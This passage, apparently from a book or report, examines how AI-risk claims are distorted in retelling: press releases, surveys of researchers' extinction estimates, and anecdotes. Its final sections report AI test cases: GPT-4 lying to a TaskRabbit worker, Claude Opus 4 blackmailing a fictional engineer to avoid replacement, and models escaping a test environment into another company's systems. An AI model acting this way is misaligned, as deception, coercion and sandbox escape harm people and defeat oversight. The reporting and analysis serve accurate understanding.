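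The study's own findings also changed as they were reported. In a press release from the University of Warwick (2018), Hills said that the more people share information, the further it gets from the facts and "the more resilient it becomes to correction". The negative tone did resist correction, but factual distortion was two-thirds lower among people who saw the originals. He also said the research explains why the world looks increasingly threatening, which is a broad conclusion to draw from 14 chains. Pacific Standard's *News on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads* repeated both remarks and added its own example, in which a report of a possible Ebola outbreak gradually becomes "We're all going to die!" The headline of NDNR's *Social Media May be Turning Bad News Into Mass Hysteria* blamed social media, but the researchers had used social media to find participants and passed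 the messages along through an online survey.

### When retelling calms people down

Retelling doesn't always favor alarming information. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) studied triclosan again with 146 participants, but looked at a single retelling instead of a chain. About half the participants first had to speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Everyone then read articles about the chemical and wrote a message to inform another person.

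The articles raised concern by 11 points out of 100 in the stressed group and by 23 points in the control group. The stressed group also wrote less alarming messages, in which 37% of statements were negative, compared with 43% in the control group. But people who reported feeling more stressed were more concerned and wrote more alarming messages. Popovic and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in concern to the body's hormonal response rather than the feeling of stress, so "stress makes people play down risks" would be a poor summary.

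In their figures, whether the retelling was more negative than the source depends on what one counts. Negative statements made up 36% of the articles and 43% of the control group's messages. The share of positive statements also grew, because participants had mostly cut neutral material. The ratio of negative to positive statements fell from four to one in the articles to a little over three to one in the messages, so by that measure the retelling was slightly milder.

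*Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes another experiment, in which players in a network could send each other danger signals or safe signals before a possible disaster. Players were more likely to start passing on safe signals than danger signals, whether or not a disaster was coming. When a disaster was coming in the first round, false reassurance spread further than true warnings. Warnings did better in later rounds, once the players had some experience. This is discouraging for warnings about a hazard that nobody has experienced.

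### Exaggeration that starts in the press office

Scientists often blame journalists for hype. To find out where it comes from, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, 2014). They counted a statement as exaggerated if, compared with the journal article, it gave readers more direct advice, made a correlation sound more like a cause, or applied animal research to humans.

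One scale for claims about causes ranks them by small differences in wording. "Drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is weaker than "can increase", which is weaker than "increases". The same differences separate a cautious warning about AI from a confident one.

Between 33% and 40% of the press releases were exaggerated, depending on the type. The news stories usually followed them.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
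|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, Sumner and colleagues report that the odds of exaggerated news were 20 times higher when the press release was exaggerated. The news was exaggerated 81% of the time when the release was, and 18% of the time when it wasn't. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these percentages give odds of about 4.3 and 0.2. A reporter who wrote that news was "20 times as likely" to be exaggerated would overstate the result, since 81% is four and a half times 18%. The reporter would also be wrong to write that the releases caused the exaggeration, because the study found a correlation and the journal articles may have misled some journalists.

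Exaggerated press releases were not significantly more likely to get coverage. Scientists share responsibility for the exaggeration with their press officers, because universities rarely send out a release that the scientists haven't approved.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 British releases from 2014 and 2015 and partly confirmed the result. Causal claims were exaggerated in 82% of news stories when the release exaggerated them and in 16% when it did not, almost the same figures as before. The pattern was similar for animal research. For advice the association disappeared, perhaps because the definition of exaggeration was too broad. It would include a press officer adding "don't eat too much chocolate" to a release about chocolate's benefits, which goes beyond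 the journal article but doesn't hype anything. The paper also cites a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were about one and a half times as likely to get coverage as other releases.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether more careful press releases produce more careful news. They ran a randomized trial with 312 releases from nine press offices, which led to 2,257 news items. For some releases, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. For others, they suggested an explicit caveat, such as a sentence explaining that an observational study cannot establish causes. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only a trivial synonym change. Press offices could refuse the suggestions, and they turned down about four in ten.

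In the randomized comparison, headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had set out to correct the release and 52% when they had not. A much larger difference was unlikely because many of the control releases were already careful. Sorting the releases by their content gave a much wider gap, 60% against 32%, but that comparison loses the benefit of randomization. Neither comparison found evidence that careful releases got less coverage.

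Only 20% of news stories included an explicit caveat when the press release had one, and none did when the release had no caveat. On this evidence, a cautious verb in the main claim is more likely to reach the public than a separate caveat further down.

AI companies and advocacy groups also write press releases. Given the health studies, it is unsurprising that news outlets echoed the Center for AI Safety's phrase "on Scale with Nuclear War". But many AI warnings start as a post or an interview, with no press release or peer-reviewed article to compare them with.

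### Who writes the headline

Adams and colleagues analyzed headlines separately from the opening sentences of stories because a reporter normally writes the story and a sub-editor writes the headline. The sub-editor usually works from the story, so the headline is one step further from the source.

Headlines in the trial matched the evidence somewhat less often than the main claims in the news did. When a press release matched the evidence, so did 67% of the main claims and 60% of the headlines. When it did not, 39% of the main claims and 32% of the headlines still did. The extra step of retelling may explain the seven-point gap, but so may the lack of space, since "may be associated with" is hard to fit into an eight-word headline.

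A reporter can describe a warning accurately and still see it published under a headline that gets it wrong. Later retellings can repeat the error because headlines appear without their stories in search results and social posts, and people who read no further remember only the headline.

A web page can also have more than one headline. The main headline of Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, attributes the result to a single test by the American broadcaster NPR. The browser tab title omits "NPR test finds" and so presents the result as a general fact about chatbots. Fox Business also gave its report on Hubinger's estimate a second, less accurate title.

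### Machines as a link in the chain

AI now writes some of the retellings. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 20% of people across nine countries had seen a bullet-point news summary made with AI. In Britain, a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom found that one in five people use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

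The largest test of these answers is now more than a year old. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked on it with the BBC and other members in 18 countries. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. According to the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanied the study, 45% of the answers had at least one "significant issue", meaning a problem that could materially mislead the user.

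The 45% figure includes answers with problems other than inaccuracy. About a third of the answers had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, including made-up or outdated information. Radiodays Europe puts the rate of significant issues at 76% for Gemini, 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity, so the average without Gemini would have been about 34%. The judges also had a stake in the result, since public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and the EBU campaigns for rules on how AI companies use news.

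These rates are for 2025 products. Better access to current information would fix some of the errors, such as naming Francis as pope weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him. The old figures still circulate, though. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited the 45% when reporting the EBU's latest demands, but it gave the study's date, so readers could see how old the number was.

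In a more recent test, from August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard (a company that rates the reliability of news sources) put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test did not check whether chatbots keep qualifiers when they retell a claim, and a chatbot that recognizes a Russian falsehood may still drop the "more than" from a probability.

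Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) studied how chatbots tend to state scientific findings more broadly than the papers they summarize. "The drug helped patients in this trial" might become "the drug helps patients". A reader checking only for invented facts would miss the loss of "in this trial". AI summaries can also weaken a claim, as the OECD's did with Coxon's warning.

### The odds of surviving four retellings

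Suppose a qualifier such as "could" has a 0.8 probability of surviving each retelling, and that the retellings are independent. The probability that it survives two retellings is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. For four retellings it is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the qualifier is more likely than not to be gone.

The 0.8 is an illustration, though it happens to match the later steps of the triclosan chains. The result depends heavily on the starting number.

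| Chance of surviving each retelling | After two retellings | After four retellings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 0.64 (roughly the rate in *Bad News Has Wings*) | 0.41 | 0.17 |

A claim with more qualifiers is more likely to lose at least one when it is retold. If a forecast has three qualifiers, and each has an independent 80% chance of surviving each retelling, all three survive four retellings only 7% of the time.

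Real reporting chains break the assumption of independence in several ways, some of which help preserve the original claim. For example, a journalist can go back to the source and restore what an earlier writer dropped, which the people in the triclosan chains couldn't do.

Suppose ten outlets each receive a claim through a separate chain of four retellings, and each chain has a 0.59 chance of losing the claim's qualifier. The chance that all ten lose it is 0.59^10, or about half a percent. But if all ten rewrite the same news agency story and the agency dropped the qualifier, it will be missing from all ten unless somebody checks. A reader may then think the ten matching reports confirm one another, even though they all come from the same story.

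People also tend to pass on claims from others who think as they do. Cheng and Jin (2025), in *Echo Chambers and Homophily in the Diffusion of Risk Information*, analyzed 388,722 reposts about genetically modified organisms on the Chinese platform Weibo. Users who shared each other's posts tended to have similar attitudes, especially if they opposed the technology, but many also shared posts from people who disagreed with them.

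If half of all chains consist of careful people who keep a qualifier 95% of the time, and half consist of careless people who keep it 65% of the time, the average is still 80%. After four retellings, the qualifier survives in 81% of the careful chains and 18% of the careless ones. That averages 50%, compared with 41% if everyone kept it 80% of the time. Sorting people this way makes the average retelling more accurate, but leaves one audience with a much worse version than the other.

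Finally, some qualifiers are easier to lose than others. A "could" inside a famous quotation is repeated with the quotation, but caveats in the last paragraph disappear when an editor cuts the story from the bottom.

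## How survey answers become "what experts believe"

One of the most repeated statistics about AI extinction is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of it. It comes from one question that 162 people answered in a 2022 survey. A larger survey a year later found almost the same percentage, but many people who repeated the statistic misstated who had answered the question or what event it described.

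### One question, 162 answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed machine learning researchers between June and August 2022. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major conferences, in 2021, and received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17% (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

In a general question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome (the middle one when all answers are put in order) was 5%. But 48% of respondents gave that outcome at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

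AI Impacts also asked random subsets of respondents one of two narrower questions. One was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." It got 149 answers, with a median of 5%. The other replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and got 162 answers, with a median of 10%. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, counted 81 of those 162 answers at 10% or more, which is the "half" in "half of AI researchers".

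Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could end in disaster, so disaster from losing control can't be more probable than disaster from AI advances in general. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, suggested that the higher median for the loss-of-control question might be due to chance in who received which question (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*). The same gap appeared a year later with many more respondents, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. People may find a disaster more believable when the question includes a cause.

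### Two versions on the same day

The statistic became famous through "The AI Dilemma", a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which published the talk on March 24, 2023. The first takeaway listed in "The AI Dilemma" is that half of AI researchers put the chance of humans going extinct "from their inability to control AI" at 10% or more. This wording keeps the failure of control but drops "disempowerment", and it describes 162 authors from two conferences as AI researchers in general.

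That same day, the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Harris and Raskin (2023). It restored "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" but dropped the condition that humans fail to control AI. The essay therefore describes the question about AI advances, whose median was 5%, but gives the result of the question about control. It also says the survey asked "over 700 top academics and researchers" about this, which is roughly the number of people who took any part of the survey.

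The physicist Max Tegmark dropped both details in Time magazine. In the sentence Sundin quotes, Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more. The news anchor Lester Holt was more accurate in a television interview transcribed in *Video Link*. He told viewers that "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That closely matches the general question, which 559 people answered.

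Raskin then asked Holt to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it expect a 10% chance of a crash. The Times essay opens with the same memorable comparison. An aircraft engineer's estimate would draw on test flights and records of earlier crashes, whereas the researchers were guessing about a machine that, as Sundin pointed out, nobody knew how to build.

Sundin also made a mistake. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 invitations and reported a response rate of 4%, as if nearly everyone had declined to answer, but AI Impacts had shown the question to only some of the respondents. The small number of answers is still a weakness. Even a random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the people who took the survey may not be typical. This is a reason to doubt the 50% figure, but it doesn't justify the "No" in Sundin's headline.

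### How 5%, 16% and "half" can all be right

Suppose eleven researchers answer one question about extinction, and eleven others answer a slightly different one. These numbers are invented.

| | Answers in order (%) | Median | Mean | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 5% | 15.7% | 5 of 11 |
| Group B | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10% | 16.2% | 6 of 11 |

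The groups differ by one answer, which is 5% in Group A and 10% in Group B. The median doubles because that answer is the sixth of eleven, in the middle. The share of people who said 10% or more also rises from less than half to more than half, while the mean hardly changes.

The mean is about three times the median in Group A because a few very high answers pull it up. One answer of 80% makes up nearly half of the total. A reporter could truthfully write that the typical researcher in Group A said 5%, or that the average was about 16%. But "researchers think there is a 5% chance" would be misleading, since only two of the eleven gave that answer and the others ranged from 0% to 80%.

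People like round numbers, so many survey answers cluster at 5% and 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

### The larger survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with researchers who had published in six venues instead of two. It contacted around 20,000 of them, and 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2023 survey also included a third narrow question, which repeats the one about AI advances with a limit of 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both years, and the 2024 preprint gives the means.

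| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | not reported |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 50% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
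| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 2023 results support "half" only for the question about control. For the other questions, the share was between 38% and 47%, so anyone who says "half" without describing the question is citing the highest result. On the general question, the share fell by ten percentage points in a year.

News reports misstated the 2023 survey's results in different ways. The headline of Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* presents the median answer, 5%, as an opinion the researchers shared. The article says a majority thought there was a 5% chance, but that majority, 58%, put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% *or more*. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called 5% the "mean" prediction, but the real mean was about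 three times as high.

Gizmodo also made the results sound milder. It wrote that "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance to extinction through loss of control, when 51% of those asked did. It also reported that roughly half of the optimists gave a bad outcome a "non-zero" chance. That half had given it at least 5%, so the share who gave it more than zero must be at least as high.

One error was in the paper itself. Grace and colleagues write that 51% of respondents to the question about control estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. This is impossible if the median was 10%, because no more than half of a group can be above its median. The 51% must include people who answered exactly 10%, and they correctly write "at least" in the abstract. IFLScience repeated the error by quoting the faulty sentence from the preprint word for word.

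### How "disempowerment" disappears

Permanent disempowerment could mean that people are still alive but have lost all control over their future. Someone who sees a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction should answer 10% to the AI Impacts question, which covers both outcomes. If a reporter then writes that this person sees a 10% chance of extinction, the figure is five times too high.

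Grace, who wrote the survey, was the first to shorten its result. Her August 2022 announcement gave the "median chance of human extinction from AI in general" as 5% and put the full wording in a footnote. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025, she explained that she had included disempowerment because she was interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. She conceded that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, because nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and some evidence suggests it was a small part. "Existential catastrophe" would be a better short form, since it covers both outcomes.

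Forecasters who were asked only about extinction gave lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI specialists gave a median of 3% for AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, was 0.38%. The forecasters were different people from the survey respondents, and their question covered only the period to 2100, so the wording about extinction can't explain the whole gap between the two groups' answers.

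### Only 3%?

By contrast, 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk when a University College London survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take the survey and analyzed 4,260 responses. They sorted the 3,718 answers to this question by hand into about 50 categories.

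Only 3% named existential risk as their top worry, but no worry was very common. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, compared with 4.5% for bias and 4% for privacy. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from existential risk. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so between 4% and about 10% of people gave an answer that fell into at least one of these four. Combining related categories raises the totals for other worries too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

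The 3% and the 51% can both be right because they come from different questions. A researcher may believe there is a 10% chance that AI eventually destroys humanity and be certain that it is already filling the internet with fake videos. She can answer "10%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to University College London without contradicting herself. Similarly, in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents who rated a list of scenarios thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, even though the median respondent gave human extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance.

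Retellings of the 3% often turn "not my biggest worry" into "not a worry". Karanam, a member of the London team, answered the headline question *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". In the article, Karanam was more careful, noting that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) made the same change in its headline. It also described the 3% as a share of "the people actually building the systems", though 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

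The two teams have criticized each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities hides their uncertainty and treats them as if they could see the future. Grace replies that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers. But her 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% includes only the responses the London team analyzed. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started their survey.

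Both papers also report answers that were more than a year old at publication. The London team published in March 2026 but collected its answers in the summer of 2024. The AI Impacts paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, two years after the survey. At that time, Grace was still describing the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon".

### Newer surveys and panels

More recent surveys have asked smaller or more unusual groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the figure for AI researchers. The study attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are more likely to be worried about the risk. It also notes that the question had changed slightly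 and that AI had advanced in the meantime.

Self-selection can also affect surveys of specialists. A reader commenting on the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* observed that people who think advanced AI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The survey can show what AI safety leaders think, but a headline that calls them "AI experts" would suggest a much broader group.

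In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put more effort into their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explaining their reasoning in writing. Even so, its first report misdescribed one result. The institute had asked panelists to predict what percentage of their fellow panelists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" without believing that rapid progress had a 23% chance of happening. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

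### The objections, and Grace's replies

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys worry most about who answers them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many skeptics did the same, the results would overstate how worried researchers are.

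Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that participants received $50, which gave people without strong opinions a reason to respond. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those people are unlikely to have joined out of alarm.

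This is a good answer to the charge of self-selection, but it supports the objection that many respondents were guessing about something they had barely considered. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many highly skilled machine learning experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey, as she does most requests from strangers. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email to answer. Grace and colleagues found that respondents' seniority made little difference to the probability they gave an extremely bad outcome. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. The results therefore can't show what researchers at those conferences would have said.

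The questions have critics too. Dietterich objected to assuming that machines will one day outperform people at everything. The general question assumes this, but the narrower questions about extinction and disempowerment do not. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen.

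There is good evidence that wording affects the answers. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116, although these are nearly the same event. In another study, college graduates gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. Grace says that, to her knowledge, nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who meant a tiny number would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. That is plausible, but none of the AI Impacts questions included such examples, so their agreement with one another doesn't show whether the examples would have lowered the estimates.

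Critics also point to the study's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the published study, and Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has had support from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace says that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to participants. Her team has published the questions and the anonymized data, so outsiders can check those, though not her motives.

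Grace largely accepts the objection that AI researchers have no record of forecasting such events accurately. She calls their answers "rough estimates" and sees "little reason" to think they are highly reliable. But she defends the survey because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false even if every number in it is wrong.

### Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%

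Survey reports at least make clear that the numbers are opinions, but this can easily get lost when the number is a famous scientist's estimate. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, wrote that Hinton "has said there's a 10–20% chance" of AI causing human extinction within three decades. They identify the speaker, the event and the deadline, and they note in the next sentence that there is no consensus. Still, "there's a 10–20% chance" makes Hinton's opinion sound like a calculated forecast.

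Anyone can check a forecaster's 20% chance of rain by looking up whether it rained on about a fifth of the days with that forecast. Hinton's estimate can't be tested this way because humanity can go extinct only once. His number, like Hubinger's "more than 10%", is a statement of how strongly he believes something. The belief deserves attention because he knows the technology well, but the range from 10% to 20% is not a margin of error.

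Axios wrote in September 2026 that leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction, and called the odds "chilling" if taken at face value. "Calculate" suggests a method that would give the same answer to anyone who used it. A companion article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), said that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade, wording that makes their opinion sound like a fact they had been hiding. The same article also quoted a better description of such numbers, that they are a "gut feeling".

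Axios also listed Hinton's figure beside estimates from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. Such lists make estimates of different things look like estimates of the same thing. The 25% that CNN attributed to Amodei was the chance that things "could all end terribly", with no deadline, while Hinton's figure is for extinction within thirty years. A reporter can avoid most of this confusion by writing that Hinton "puts the chance at" 10% to 20%.

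## How a test or thought experiment becomes an event

Readers can tell that a survey number reflects opinion, but a story about an AI that lied to a stranger or broke into a company sounds like a record of something that happened. Some of these stories describe real events. Others describe a laboratory test or a scenario invented to make a point, and a headline rarely has room to explain which.

Car makers crash cars into concrete walls to see what happens to the dummies inside. A reporter could truthfully write that a new model hit a wall at 40 miles an hour and crushed the driver's legs, but readers would picture an accident on a road. The test is good evidence about the car, but only for someone who knows that engineers chose the speed and that the driver was a dummy.

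Readers of an alarming AI anecdote need to know who set up the scenario, what people told the system, what humans did during the test, how often the behavior occurred, and whether it affected anything outside the test. These facts fill in two of the six points of comparison, the conditions and the basis.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a drone that scored points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator to approve each strike. Whenever the operator refused, the drone lost a chance to score. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, according to the society's summary, which Vice quoted at length. When trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication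 tower that carried the operator's orders.

The society's summary originally called this "one simulated test", in a passage that Gizmodo preserved. On Thursday, June 1, Vice ran the story under a headline about a drone that "goes rogue" and kills its operator in a simulated test. According to Channel 4, the story had tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours.

Vice then changed the headline three times in eleven hours. At 8:37 that evening, it put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no one had died. Shortly before 1 a.m., it reported that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. At 7:30 a.m., it added that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke". The drone came from a hypothetical "thought experiment" outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

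The quotation marks corrected Vice's own wording, since even in Hamilton's version the death was simulated. The later changes corrected Hamilton's false claim, which Vice had reported accurately. An Air Force spokesperson told Vice that the colonel's comments "were taken out of context", but the summary quotes him as saying "We trained the system", which is hard to read in any context as describing something nobody did. The post came from the society that hosted the talk, though Fast Company Middle East's column *POV* blamed "another shady blog post". Hamilton said he had misspoken, not that the society had misquoted him. Vice's mistake was to publish before hearing back from the two Air Force units it had asked for comment.

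Other retellings left out more. Fox News' headline, as Channel 4 quotes it, included the words "drone simulation kills operator", as if the simulation had killed someone. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) examined a tweet that said "The AI then started attacking the human operators". The word "simulation" appeared only in a screenshot attached to the tweet.

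The correction reached a lot of people too, since several large outlets and fact-checkers published it within days. But the false version kept circulating. An Instagram video posted on June 2, the day of the retraction, claimed that the drone "had a mind of its own". Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, rated the video false. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found people still sharing the story after the clarification. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* described the correction as "largely ignored". That may be right, but showing it would require audience figures for both the story and the correction.

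The story is a thought experiment illustrating the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off. It gives designers a reason to be careful about how they score a weapon's performance, but it isn't evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

### The worker who solved GPT-4's CAPTCHA

The best-known story about GPT-4 is based on a real test, but the model had more human help than most retellings mention. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to new computers. One task required getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI described the test in GPT-4's system card, a safety document published with the model.

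The model sent messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

Vice's headline was that GPT-4 had "hired" an unwitting worker, which suggests that the model thought of the plan and carried it out alone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through the center's more detailed account in June 2023 and found that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, because GPT-4 could not browse the web. GPT-4 did come up with the lie about poor eyesight without being told to.

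Retellings also tend to omit that the model mostly failed the test. According to the system card, the versions of GPT-4 that the center tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI gave the anecdote as a single illustration and did not report how often GPT-4 lied in similar situations.

The worker was a real person outside the laboratory who did not know they were taking part in a test. They were actually deceived, although the harm was trivial, so it would be wrong in that respect to say "it was only a test".

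OpenAI's short account was accurate but incomplete, so the company had nothing to retract. The missing details came out three months later on a specialist's blog, and many people who retold the story afterward left them out. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Yuval Noah Harari still wrote that GPT-4 went to the hiring site and contacted the worker by itself.

### The engineer whom Claude "blackmailed"

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model often attempted blackmail in one test. Researchers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a newer AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing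 Claude's values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

The researchers invented the engineer, the affair and the company, and designed the scenario so that Claude could either blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred to make its case by honest means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% comes from one situation that the researchers built to draw out the worst behavior they could, so it is almost no evidence of how often Claude would threaten the people who use it to write emails.

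TechCrunch said in its headline that the model turns to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline", which sounds as if Anthropic's engineers had received the threats. The article explained that the scenario involved a fictional company.

The researchers did not tell Claude to blackmail anyone, although skeptics sometimes say they did. They supplied a motive, a secret and a lack of alternatives, and the model chose the threat. In a follow-up study that June, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, and blackmail was common among them. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it had written in its reasoning that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it had written that this was a test. This is evidence against the idea that it was playing along with an obvious game, although what a model writes about its beliefs may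 not reflect them reliably. Anthropic also said it had seen no such behavior in real use.

The original document included the facts that make this story less alarming, so nobody had to publish a correction. Later coverage seems to have mostly kept them. When CBS's *60 Minutes* retold the story in November 2025, it described a stress test at a fake company with a fictional employee. Perhaps a qualifier is more likely to be repeated when it is part of the story from the start than when it comes in a retraction the next morning.

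### When the targets were real

In the summer of 2026, the opposite mistake, treating a real event as only a test, became possible. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported its first findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta confirmed a similar case in August, and Google confirmed one in September.

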